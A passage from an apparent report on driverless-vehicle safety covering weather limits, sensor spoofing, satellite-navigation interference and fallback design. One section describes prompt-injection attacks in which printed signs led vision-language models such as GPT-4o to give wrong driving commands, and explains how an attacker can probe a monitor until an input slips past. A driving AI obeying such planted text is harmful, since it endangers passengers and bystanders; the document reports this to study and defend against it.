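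Waymo resumed service the next day but was stricter with the following storm. After several days of talks with the city, it stopped service at 4 a.m. on November 23, before the expected rain and coastal flooding. It gave no reopening date but said service would return gradually as the weather improved. Waymo had also paused its San Francisco service in December 2025 in response to an official flash-flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*.

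### When the cameras cannot judge their own view

A visibility limit works only if the vehicle can detect how well its sensors are seeing. NHTSA has been investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can do so. Tesla began removing radar from the system in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. It added software to detect when glare, fog or dust degrades the cameras' view and to alert the driver, who is supposed to take over.

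NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that the agency had identified nine by March 18, 2026, one of them fatal. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's replies also revealed crashes in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

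In San Antonio, Waymo's car detected the water but responded badly, whereas Tesla's software often did not recognise that visibility was poor. A stricter visibility limit would not have helped, because the system measured visibility too late or not at all. The system also judges the cameras' view from their own images, so if haze hides a lorry, the road may look empty.

Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The company has since announced a way of processing camera signals, "direct photon-counting", that it says eliminates the effect of glare. In March, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had installed it or in which cars. The regulator suspects that crashes were undercounted, because gaps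 in Tesla's data and labelling made similar cases hard to find.

The investigation is now an engineering analysis, a stage that often precedes a recall but can end without one. It covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. On July 2 the regulator sent Tesla 24 further requests in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with a reply due by August 12. Several cover information that a well-written ODD would already contain. Tesla must list the poor-visibility conditions in which the system keeps driving, those in which it hands over to the driver, and those it cannot recognise.

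NHTSA also wants to know how much time passes between the obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it, the alert and the handover. At 65 mph a car travels about 95 feet per second, so with a total delay of three seconds it would travel about 290 feet before the driver began to react.

Other requests concern false alarms. NHTSA asks which updates reduced needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they also made the system miss more real hazards. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. Drivers can overlook a quiet alert, though they may also ignore one that sounds too often.

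The letter also asks Tesla to account for its public claims, including Elon Musk's statement that the system "can operate in all conditions", which gives drivers who believe it little reason to watch for fog.

### The cost of limits and what they leave out

Operators can use reports from their cars to find hazards that weather services miss. After one car finds a flooded street, the operator can close it to the rest of the fleet within seconds, but the first car gets no such warning. If Waymo's cars pass a street at random, once every 20 minutes on average, a new flood there will go unreported for an average of 20 minutes unless someone else notices it. That time is shorter with a larger fleet and longer on a quiet road at night.

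Pausing early avoids some of these first encounters, but many of the pauses will be unnecessary. Suppose a flood that strands cars costs an operator 20 times as much as a day without service, and a pause prevents the whole loss. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of such a flood is above 5%. If the operator pauses when the chance is exactly 5%, 19 in 20 of those pauses will be unnecessary. During a pause, some passengers will travel with human drivers, who injure more people per mile on average, though that comparison may not hold in a storm. A pause can also help emergency crews by keeping roads clear, which was one of Waymo's reasons for stopping on November 23.

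Some conditions are missing from the ODD because engineers didn't think to include them, or imagined them only on a smaller scale. Waymo's procedure for dark traffic lights had worked in smaller power cuts, but the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 led the company to give its cars specific information about outages, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Engineers can write the ODD as a list of permitted conditions and forbid everything else, but the software can check only the quantities that someone chose to measure.

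Airlines have worked with weather limits, called minima, for decades. For a standard instrument landing, the crew typically needs a runway visual range of at least 550 metres, measured by instruments beside the runway. If the reported range is too low, airline rules generally forbid the crew to continue the approach beyond a set point. Even if the range is sufficient, the pilots must see the runway or its lights by a set height, usually 200 feet, or climb away. When the forecast requires it, they also carry enough fuel to reach another airport.

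Driverless taxis have no equivalent of a runway measurement for most streets, because nobody measures the water depth at every junction. A car that stops at the edge of a flood may also be blocking the only way out. Water-level sensors at underpasses and low crossings would give operators something closer to a runway measurement in places that are known to flood, but they would not help on a street where a water main bursts for the first time.

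## Inputs made to deceive: altered signs, false sensor signals and satellite-navigation interference

An operator can keep its cars away from floods and fog, but someone can still try to deceive the cars on an approved street on a clear day. Researchers have fooled driving systems, mostly in experiments, with stickers on road signs, false laser signals and printed instructions. Armed forces and others now disrupt the satellite navigation of aircraft and ships daily, and these incidents form the largest record of deliberate interference in everyday service.

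### What changes when a person chooses the input

Rarity limits the harm from accidental hazards. If a confusing scene arises by chance once in 100 million miles, a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week will meet it about once a year. But a person who sets up the same scene at a busy junction can present it to every car that passes. The frequency then depends on how many people want to do this, how hard it is and how likely they are to get caught, none of which can be estimated from test mileage.

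Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so if one misreads an altered sign, the others probably will too, and a single software fix can protect them all.

An attacker can also adapt to the monitor. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of the unfamiliar inputs that arise by accident. An attacker with a private copy of the monitor can try one input after another until one gets through, then use that one every time. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the attacker has a better than even chance of finding such an input within 14 attempts and a 90% chance within 45. The monitor's 95% detection rate for accidental inputs does not apply to the input the attacker picks.

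Attackers rarely have a copy of a commercial driving system, and a physical object made to deceive one has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light. These difficulties explain much of the gap between laboratory results and tests on real cars.

### Altered road signs

In 2018, a research team designed stickers that made sign-recognition models miss a stop sign. A computer designs such stickers by changing a pattern repeatedly until a model fails on pictures of the sign. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that the attack worked in 63.5% of the 2018 team's attempts. The success rate was 18.9% against models that the team had not used to design the stickers.

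Wang and colleagues tested whether such attacks work on cars sold to the public. They reproduced the 2018 attack and two later ones, from 2019 and 2022, using two publicly available models to design the stickers. They then drove four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years towards altered stop signs and 25 mph signs on a rooftop car park. They counted an attack as successful if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

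The team tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and the model used to design the attack, running each three times. The attack succeeded in every run of two combinations and failed in every run of the other 28, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% against models other than those used to design the attacks. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, which still recognised the altered speed-limit signs. The 2022 attack, which had the highest success rate in the original papers at 89.8%, failed on all four cars.

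Three runs are too few to rule out any single combination, because an attack that worked 63% of the time would still fail all three about 5% of the time. But 84 failures in 90 runs are good evidence that these stickers generally do not work on commercial cars. The cars were driven at only 5 mph, so they took about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign. At 40 mph they would take less than 3 seconds and have fewer chances to recognise the sign, so the attacks might succeed more often.

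The success rate was low partly because many cars store the signs they detect. The researchers showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, while an attack that makes the car register a fake sign has to work only once.

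Suppose a car remembers any sign it reads and has ten independent chances to read each one, and an attack works half the time at each chance. To hide a real sign, the attack must work all ten times, which has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. To get a fake sign into the car's memory, it must work at least once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%. Averaging over single images would give 50% for both. The real difference is smaller because successive images are correlated, but it is still large. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from a published 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less.

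But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the only car the stickers deceived has a memory for signs, and the only car without one resisted every attack. The commercial models probably also differ too much from the public models used to design the stickers for the attacks to transfer fully. That protection would weaken if an attacker could buy the car and test stickers on it, as the two perfectly reliable combinations suggest.

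These were also driver-assistance systems. A driverless taxi usually has a detailed map that includes permanent signs, which should make a missing stop sign easier to notice. The map helps less with temporary signs, real or fake.

### False lidar, radar and camera signals

A lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and the pulse travels out and back, so a timing error of 10 nanoseconds changes the measured distance by 1.5 metres. An attacker who sends false light pulses to the sensor can produce false distance readings without touching the car or its computers. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) explains that such an attack is very difficult for the sensor to detect, because the false signal arrives through the same physical channel as the real one.

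Early experiments showed that attackers can deceive lidar. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey of attacks and defences, describes one that made a lidar place a wall at the wrong distance and another that made a lidar ignore real echoes. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) describes a third, in which false echoes made a vehicle's control unit start emergency braking for a large object that did not exist. It also cites a 2019 finding that machine learning made lidar attacks harder, presumably because false points also have to form a shape that the model recognises.

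Later work has attacked the car's estimate of its own position, which many driverless cars make by matching laser (lidar) scans to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) sent false signals to lidars on real ground vehicles and shifted the estimated position by more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane. The attack worked on all three of the common matching algorithms tested. This does not show that a commercial taxi would leave its lane, since a full driving system can compare the result with its cameras, wheel sensors and motion sensors.

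There is less to report on other sensors. The 2021 survey describes an experiment in which a projector showed fake traffic signs to a vehicle's camera and the vehicle treated them as real. Wang and colleagues also cite work on jamming and spoofing radar.

A false reading does not necessarily lead to a crash. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, traces the steps between the two. For example, false lidar signals can hide a moving object only if the lidar dominates the combined estimate from all the sensors and the attack continues without interruption while the object is close. If an attack deceived the lidar 80% of the time, but the other conditions held in only a quarter of those cases, it would succeed against the whole car 20% of the time.

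### Written text that redirects a vehicle

The vision-language models that may help a car understand a fire hose or a road worker can also read text. This makes them vulnerable to a new kind of attack called prompt injection, in which someone puts an instruction into material that a model is only supposed to analyse. On a road, the instruction could be on a poster or a handheld sign.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested how OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL, an openly available model, respond to printed instructions. They added signs to street images and asked the model what the car should do. They also put printed signs in front of a small robot vehicle's camera while another vehicle blocked its path, so the correct command was to stop. The table shows how often the model gave the wrong command the researchers wanted.

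| Test | Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street images | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| Street images | InternVL | 33% | 51% |
| Robot, sign on the other vehicle | GPT-4o | 4% | 88% |
| Robot, sign beside the path | GPT-4o | 4% | 93% |
| Robot, sign on the other vehicle | InternVL | 17% | 54% |
| Robot, sign beside the path | InternVL | 17% | 42% |

GPT-4o was more vulnerable than InternVL, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's better reading. InternVL often gave the wrong command even with no sign present, so its figures include errors the sign didn't cause. On the street images, the sign raised InternVL's rate of wrong commands by only about 18 percentage points.

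GPT-4o's written reasoning did not prevent the attack from working. In one robot test, its explanation mentioned the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, but then cited the sign as a reason to think that moving forward was safe. The attack also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so people nearby might not understand a sign that the model can read.

The researchers assumed that the attacker knows the model's standing instructions and can test signs on it beforehand. This preparation matters because some simple hand-held signs had no effect. They also used general-purpose models with no extra training for driving. The results therefore show a serious weakness in this way of building a driving system, but not a success rate against a commercial taxi. Keeping outsiders away from the model's text input is still not enough to prevent such attacks. *Physical Prompt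 Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also describes attacks that use only text placed in the surroundings.

Another attack inserts a false instruction directly into the model's text input. In *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a test of driving models, a single inserted sentence could make a model abandon the driving task regardless of what the cameras showed. An attacker would need access to the software, for example through a compromised navigation app or cloud service, so ordinary computer security is the main defence.

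Removing all text from the images would prevent attacks with signs, but the car would miss real instructions. Burbano and colleagues point out that driverless cars already struggle with road workers who hold up signs. A car also cannot accept signs only from approved people, because anyone on a public street may need to warn it of a danger.

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes an unprotected model that, in edited street scenes, turned right because of an advertisement and drove ahead despite a road-closed sign. After the researchers added a check that compares text with the rest of the scene, the model classed the advertisement as irrelevant and drove on. In a simulated drone landing, the check rejected a misleading message because people were visible on the roof.

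This check is promising because it tests whether the text makes sense in its surroundings. But an attacker who knows about it can choose a message that fits the scene. A false diversion sign beside real roadworks would be hard to reject this way, and it would probably deceive human drivers too.

### Traffic cones and other simple interference

People can interfere with driverless cars without knowing anything about AI. In July 2023, activists from a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise taxis to protest against the expansion of driverless services. The cars stopped and generally did not move until someone removed the cone.

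The protest affected working taxis on public streets, but it was not a controlled test and gives no reliable success rate. Better object recognition might not have helped. A car could identify the cone correctly and still have good reason to stop, because it cannot remove an object that may be blocking its sensors. The activists exploited this cautious response, and the main harm from it is blocked traffic.

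### Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation

Aircraft and ships find their position with global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS. A receiver calculates its position by comparing the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The record of attacks on these receivers shows how crews and equipment cope with deliberately false inputs in daily service. It does not show how often a learned AI model would fail, because the receivers use fixed calculations instead of learning from examples. Driverless cars use the same signals, and the 2021 survey describes an attack designed to lead one off its route.

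Jamming drowns out satellite-navigation signals with noise, so the receiver can't determine its position. Spoofing replaces them with false signals, so the receiver may give a wrong position without warning. Hunt (2026) explains in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* that both are possible because the signals are very weak after travelling more than 20,000 kilometres. Interference became a significant problem for aircraft and ships after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

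Reports of jamming were 67% higher in 2025 than in 2023, and reports of spoofing were 193% higher, according to the airline association IATA (2026). IATA's flight data also show an estimated 59 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022 (The Hitavada, *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern*, 2025). Hunt quotes a tracking service's lower estimate of about 900 affected flights a day, a little under 1% of the world's flights. The two measures probably differ because one flight can lose the signal several times and not every loss comes from deliberate interference.

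GPS interference is not increasing everywhere. Latvia recorded 26 cases in its airspace in 2022 and 1,276 in 2025, but the 848 cases in the first ten months of 2026 were 27.7% fewer than in the same period of 2025, according to bb.lv's *GPS-помех над Латвией стало меньше, но проблема не исчезла* (2026).

Crews first compare the satellite position with other sources. An inertial navigation system uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to track the aircraft's movement from a known starting point. It needs no outside signal, so a jammer cannot affect it directly, but its errors grow with time. Ground radio beacons provide a separate check and can correct those errors. If the satellite position disagrees with the other sources, the crew can stop using it, navigate by the inertial system and the beacons, and report the interference to air traffic control.

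On the evening of November 9, 2026, GPS interference affected aircraft over the Netherlands and neighbouring countries for about 20 minutes. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) puts the number at around 50. UA.News' *GPS interference over Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) cites a separate analysis of tracking data for its higher figure. Seven flights approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport reported problems, and the interference disrupted satellite-based landing approaches. All seven landed safely using other systems and help from air traffic controllers. Controllers thought jamming was the likely cause and reported the event to the Dutch authority for digital infrastructure, which is investigating. Belgium's air traffic service noted that affected aircraft can switch to a standard instrument landing, which does not need satellites.

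A false position is harder to contain because other equipment on the aircraft uses it. Hunt describes spoofing that shifted cockpit maps by miles, disrupted clocks and weather radar, and set off commands to pull up when the aircraft was at a safe height. Pilots sometimes silence the terrain alarm and disconnect the clocks from GPS. Silencing the alarm removes the distraction but also a protection against flying into the ground. Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation, worries that pilots are getting used to false warnings and may stop trusting real ones.

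IATA says backup systems keep flights safe despite the interference, and Latvia's aviation agency says the same of flights in its airspace. The Schiphol landings support this. But these aircraft had trained pilots, controllers on the radio and ground equipment built up through decades of investment, whereas a driverless taxi has no crew to recognise that the displays are wrong.

### Interference at sea and the grounding of the MSC Antonia

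Shipping has had more trouble with satellite-navigation interference. An expert told a British parliamentary hearing that jamming affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026 (The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026)). The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* reports that after February 28, ships' recorded routes jumped in straight lines across open water and even land.

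The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, on May 10, 2025. Pole Star Global, a ship-tracking company, concluded that false signals had given the crew inaccurate positions (Schuler, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, 2025). The evidence came from the ship's automatic identification system, which broadcasts its position to other vessels. The broadcast positions made large jumps and at one point placed the ship about 80 kilometres inland (Maritime Risk International, *Spoofing grounding*, 2025).

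Spoofing is a plausible cause of the *MSC Antonia*'s grounding, though the tracking data alone do not prove it. The data show that the ship was broadcasting false positions, but not which instruments the officers were using or whether anyone checked the radar. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the ship's operator had not publicly confirmed the cause. It also explains how a team that relies on the electronic chart can misjudge the ship's position without any visible error. A small error near a shoal may be more dangerous than a position 80 kilometres inland, which is obviously false.

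Interference near an accident may not have caused it. The tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided off the United Arab Emirates in June 2025, a day after a warning of increased interference. Front Eagle had experienced some interference with its identification system, but its operator called the collision a navigational incident unrelated to the regional conflict, according to Lloyd's List. The Emirati ministry's preliminary finding was a navigational misjudgment on one of the vessels (Gulf News' *Ship collision off coast due to navigational misjudgment* (2025)).

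Shortly after the MSC Antonia grounding, the maritime security centre MSCIO (2025) advised ships in affected waters to consider traditional, non-electronic navigation. Britain's coastguard agency has also told ships to make sure they can navigate without GPS. A crew can, for instance, use radar to measure the distance to two known points and compare the result with the chart. But crews may not make this check. The Nautical Institute's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* describes a ship that went aground twice in 11 minutes while the bridge team concentrated on the electronic chart, although a simple radar check would have shown where they were.

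Going back to traditional methods may not be enough on a modern ship. A Royal Institute of Navigation study, which surveyed 300 captains and more than 100 other experts, found that radar, radios, speed logs and clocks often depend on the satellite receiver too (GPS World, *RIN report*). Many of them do not need satellite data for their main function. One false signal can therefore affect several instruments that the crew believes are independent.

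### Defences against an attacker who knows them

If the sensors are independent, comparing them forces an attacker to deceive more than one. The ship study shows how easily a hidden connection removes that independence. An attacker who knows the system may also find that one sensor can decide the outcome alone, as the 2025 review found for lidar. Extra lidars make an attack harder, but the 2020 survey notes that they add cost.

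A car could also compare its scans with those of nearby vehicles. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, used this method in simulation to detect false obstacles and real ones that the attack had hidden. The method assumes that the attacker can affect only one vehicle at a time. It also needs nearby vehicles whose data the car can trust.

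Physical plausibility checks are good at catching crude deception. *Inside GNSS* describes false ship positions that jumped by as much as 6,300 kilometres, which any speed limit in the software would reject. But a careful attacker can keep the false position close to the true one and change it gradually. Because inertial systems drift, the navigation software has to allow for some disagreement between inertial and satellite positions, and a slow change may stay within that allowance. Regular fixes from ground beacons or radar make the allowance smaller.

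Remembering detected signs helps a car resist attacks that hide real signs, but it makes fake signs more effective. Developers can make fake signs less effective by requiring several detections before the car stores a sign. In the earlier example, with ten chances and an attack that works half the time, requiring five detections would lower the success rate for fake signs from 99.9% to 62%, but raise the rate for hiding a real sign from 0.1% to 38%. An attacker who knows the rule can choose whichever attack it makes easier, so developers need another source of information, such as a map.

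In adversarial training, developers generate deceptive inputs and train the model to respond to them correctly. It is one of the few defences that have held up against attackers who knew how they worked. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed new attacks against nine published defences for image classifiers, defeating six completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, but even the better one classified fewer than half of the attacked photographs correctly. Those attacks made tiny changes to digital images, and a model trained to resist them may still fail on a sticker or a printed command. Burbano and colleagues expect driving models to need adversarial training aimed specifically at deceptive signs, but they did not test this.

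Any test of a defence should therefore give attackers full knowledge of it and time to adapt. The sticker tests on commercial cars did not do this, because the researchers designed the attacks on other models and did not adjust the ones that failed. Their 6.67% success rate is a fair estimate for an attacker who reuses a published method, but it is probably too low for one who can practise on the car.

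## What the vehicle does when it cannot continue

Once a monitor raises an alarm, a driverless vehicle has to respond within seconds, with nobody on board to help. Slowing down and stopping usually works, but there have been serious exceptions. In 2023, a Cruise taxi badly injured a woman by moving again after it had stopped. In 2026, about a hundred Chinese robotaxis stopped where they were and disrupted a city.

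### From the alarm to a standstill

A fallback begins with a trigger, such as a monitor's alarm, a failed sensor, weather outside the ODD, a lost data connection or a collision. The software then chooses a response that the car can still carry out. A car with one dirty camera may only need to slow down and finish the trip. If the car should not continue but can still steer and detect traffic, it can pull over. If its view of the neighbouring lanes is unreliable, it may have to stop in its own lane.

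The planning software then calculates a path and speed, and the controllers follow them while the car keeps checking that the way is clear. The manoeuvre ends in the minimal risk condition, normally with the car stopped and its hazard lights on.

Pulling over is usually better for other traffic than stopping in the lane, but it demands more of a car that already has a problem. A car at 65 mph that makes two five-second lane changes, then brakes gently at 6.5 feet per second squared, would travel about 1,650 feet in 25 seconds, relying on its sensors all the way. Stopping firmly in its own lane would take about 7 seconds of braking, but would leave a stationary car in fast traffic.

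### A time budget at 65 mph

The table shows how far a car going 65 mph (95 feet per second) travels before it stops on a dry road, if the monitor checks ten frames a second and needs four suspicious frames to raise an alarm.

| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the problem | 0.4 seconds | 38 feet |
| Choosing and planning a stop | 0.4 seconds | 38 feet |
| Waiting for the brakes to respond | 0.2 seconds | 19 feet |
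| Braking at 13 feet per second squared | 7.3 seconds | 350 feet |
| Total | 8.3 seconds | 445 feet |

The alarm must come when the hazard is at least 407 feet away. If it comes at 200 feet, the car will still be travelling at 50 mph when it reaches the hazard. Emergency braking at 23 feet per second squared would reduce that speed to 34 mph. If the alarm comes at 100 feet, even emergency braking would slow the car only to about 58 mph.

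At 25 mph, the same car would stop 74 feet after the alarm, so a warning at 100 feet would be early enough. A monitor that works well on city streets can therefore warn too late to be much use on a freeway.

A car can gain time by slowing down before it confirms a hazard. Going from 65 to 45 mph cuts the braking distance from 350 feet to about 168, and the car can speed up again if the alarm is false. Slowing gently also makes a sensitive monitor's false alarms less disruptive, although frequent slowing on a freeway increases the risk of a rear-end collision.

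### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers cannot prove that a learned driving model will respond safely to every image, but they can prove a good deal about a simple braking program. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally drives, and a switch hands control to a simple, verified backup when necessary. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, 2023) credits this architecture to the computer scientist Lui Sha. In aviation, the approach is called runtime assurance.

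The switch relies on a set of recoverable states, *R*, from which the backup can keep the vehicle safe. At each check, the switch calculates the worst state the complex controller could bring about before the next check. If that state is still in *R*, the complex controller keeps control; otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

The safety proof works one check at a time. The vehicle starts in *R* and stays there as long as each check passes. If a check fails, the backup takes over while the vehicle is still in *R*. The vehicle therefore stays safe whatever the learned model does, provided the assumptions about the vehicle and its surroundings are correct.

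Suppose a lorry is standing in the car's lane. At 65 mph, the backup needs 369 feet to stop the car, including the delay in the brakes. The switch checks every tenth of a second, and its calculation allows for the complex controller accelerating at up to 10 feet per second squared. Before the next check, the car could travel about 10 feet and its stopping distance could grow to 376 feet, so the switch must hand control to the backup before the gap falls below 386 feet.

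If the switch hands control to the backup when the lorry is 300 feet away, the backup will brake as designed but the car will still hit the lorry at about 29 mph. If it hands over at 600 feet, the car will often brake for lorries that the driving model would have steered round. Needless braking annoys passengers, surprises other drivers, and gives engineers a reason to weaken the switching condition or delay the response, as Uber did before the Tempe crash.

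The proof also holds only if the brakes achieve the assumed deceleration and the measured distance is correct. On a public street, relying on that distance usually means trusting the perception software. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) raises the related question of whether engineers can make the monitor and backup easier to verify than the learned component.

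This is easier for an aircraft taxiing on an airfield, because it can find its position without recognising every object around it. Cofer describes a design from the avionics company Collins Aerospace in which a neural network steers using a camera, while conventional monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. One monitor uses GPS, another detects the painted line with ordinary image processing, and an inertial monitor takes over if neither is available. Jamming could disable the GPS monitor without affecting the other two.

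One module selects the monitor with the highest confidence, and another tells the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Collins generates both modules from formal specifications, with a proof that they follow those specifications, but the proof does not cover the network. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and monitors time to improve their estimates, which reduces unnecessary stops on the runway. In a demonstration, Collins deliberately trained a network only on morning images and ran it in the afternoon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

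### A backup tested on a simulated runway

In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) measured how much a monitor and fallback can help. In a flight simulator, a neural network steered a Cessna along a runway at 5 metres a second, using images from a wing camera. The researchers calculated which positions and headings would lead the aircraft off the runway within ten seconds, then trained a second network to recognise images taken from them.

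This method is meant to find failures of the whole aircraft, not every mistake in the network's estimates. Some large estimation errors did no harm because the aircraft recovered, while some small ones eventually took it off the runway. In one case, the network mistook a side stripe for the centreline in daylight. The aircraft stayed on the runway from the same starting position at night, when the stripe was hard to see.

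Each time the monitor flagged an image, the fallback reduced the speed by 0.01 metres a second. With both running, the share of states that led off the runway fell from 25.75% to 14.83%, a reduction of 42%. The states tested included many close to the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, so these figures do not measure the chance of leaving the runway on an ordinary journey. Harder braking would probably have prevented more failures, because the fallback would take 20 seconds to stop the aircraft at the system's rate of 25 images a second.

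Adjusting the monitor's threshold with the aim of detecting at least 99.5% of dangerous images raised its average detection rate across five runways from 98.0% to 99.2%, but lowered its accuracy on all images from 94.3% to 89.8%. At San Francisco's airport, which was not in the training data, it detected 99.9% of dangerous images in clear weather but was right on only 72.3% of images overall, because more than a quarter of the images caused false alarms.

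This monitor is itself a learned model, unlike the switch in a fully verified Simplex system. The monitor was poor at predicting failures caused by yellow lines on one test runway because none of the training runways had yellow lines.

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied a related system that Boeing was developing. Their check passed 82.1% of 11,108 images. When an image failed, the system took another, and it aborted after a set number of consecutive failures. The network classified the aircraft's heading correctly for 76% of the images that passed, compared with 70% of all images, so the check helped modestly.

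Five failures in a row would occur about once in 5,400 attempts if successive images were independent, which they usually are not. The analysis also assumes that the distribution of images never changes, so it excludes the unfamiliar conditions in which a fallback is most useful.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact sent her into the path of an empty Cruise taxi in the next lane. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened from an investigation Cruise commissioned. Times in the table are relative to the taxi's first contact with her.

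| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The taxi's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan suggest a collision, but the software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The taxi sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph and classifies the collision as a side impact |
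| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

The taxi could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. Its first stop may still have limited her injuries. The software had largely lost track of her by then, but it detected an unidentified obstacle and braked in case it was a person.

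The pullover was a separate mistake. The car's body blocked much of its lidar's view of the woman, and the software wrongly detected an impact to the side of the car. The car then tried to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic, moving at up to 7.7 mph. A left-side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not identify them as a person. A map error also contributed to the decision to move.

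Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car had started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging entirely. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that started moving again so quickly.

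Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car locate everyone nearby, including anyone under it, before it moves. If it recently tracked a pedestrian and then lost her, it should not treat her as gone. Waiting would sometimes cause a traffic jam, but collisions in which someone might be trapped are rare, so the added delay across the fleet would be small compared with the injuries waiting could prevent.

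The wheel-slip check probably prevented further harm, because the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The check only had to detect that the car was not moving as expected, which it could do without recognising a person, so it still worked when perception had failed. The woman survived with severe injuries.

### When stopping is the hazard

At about 9 p.m. on March 31, 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go cars began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. A traffic officer said the failure affected at least 100 cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police reported no injuries. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their cars were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage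 in China's Wuhan* (2026). One passenger's screen showed a message that help would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Local media reported others waited for nearly two hours.

Baidu had still not published the cause of the stoppage when its cars returned to some of Wuhan's suburbs in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) gives an unofficial explanation, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud service and stopped on the spot as a "minimal risk" response. It also reports several rear-end collisions. A passenger said customer service blamed a network fault, which is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it.

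If the explanation is right, the cars may have done what their designers intended. But losing a data connection does not disable the cameras, steering or brakes, so a car that could drive safely without the cloud should have been able to leave the ring road or find a better place to stop. A draft Chinese standard completed in June would require the onboard system to handle a lost connection by itself.

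A fallback that is tolerable when one car uses it can cause serious problems when 100 cars use it together. If ten recovery teams each take half an hour to move a car, clearing 100 cars will take five hours, and longer if the stranded cars block the teams. Engineers therefore need to test what happens when the whole fleet uses its fallback at once.

Stationary cars can also obstruct emergency crews. Koopman reports that Cruise's cars had repeatedly interfered with emergency crews before the October crash, creating tension with the city. One taxi collided with a fire engine, injuring the taxi's passenger. At a fire, a car that stops because it cannot interpret the scene may block the next engine, so the fallback should also include a safe way for the car to leave.

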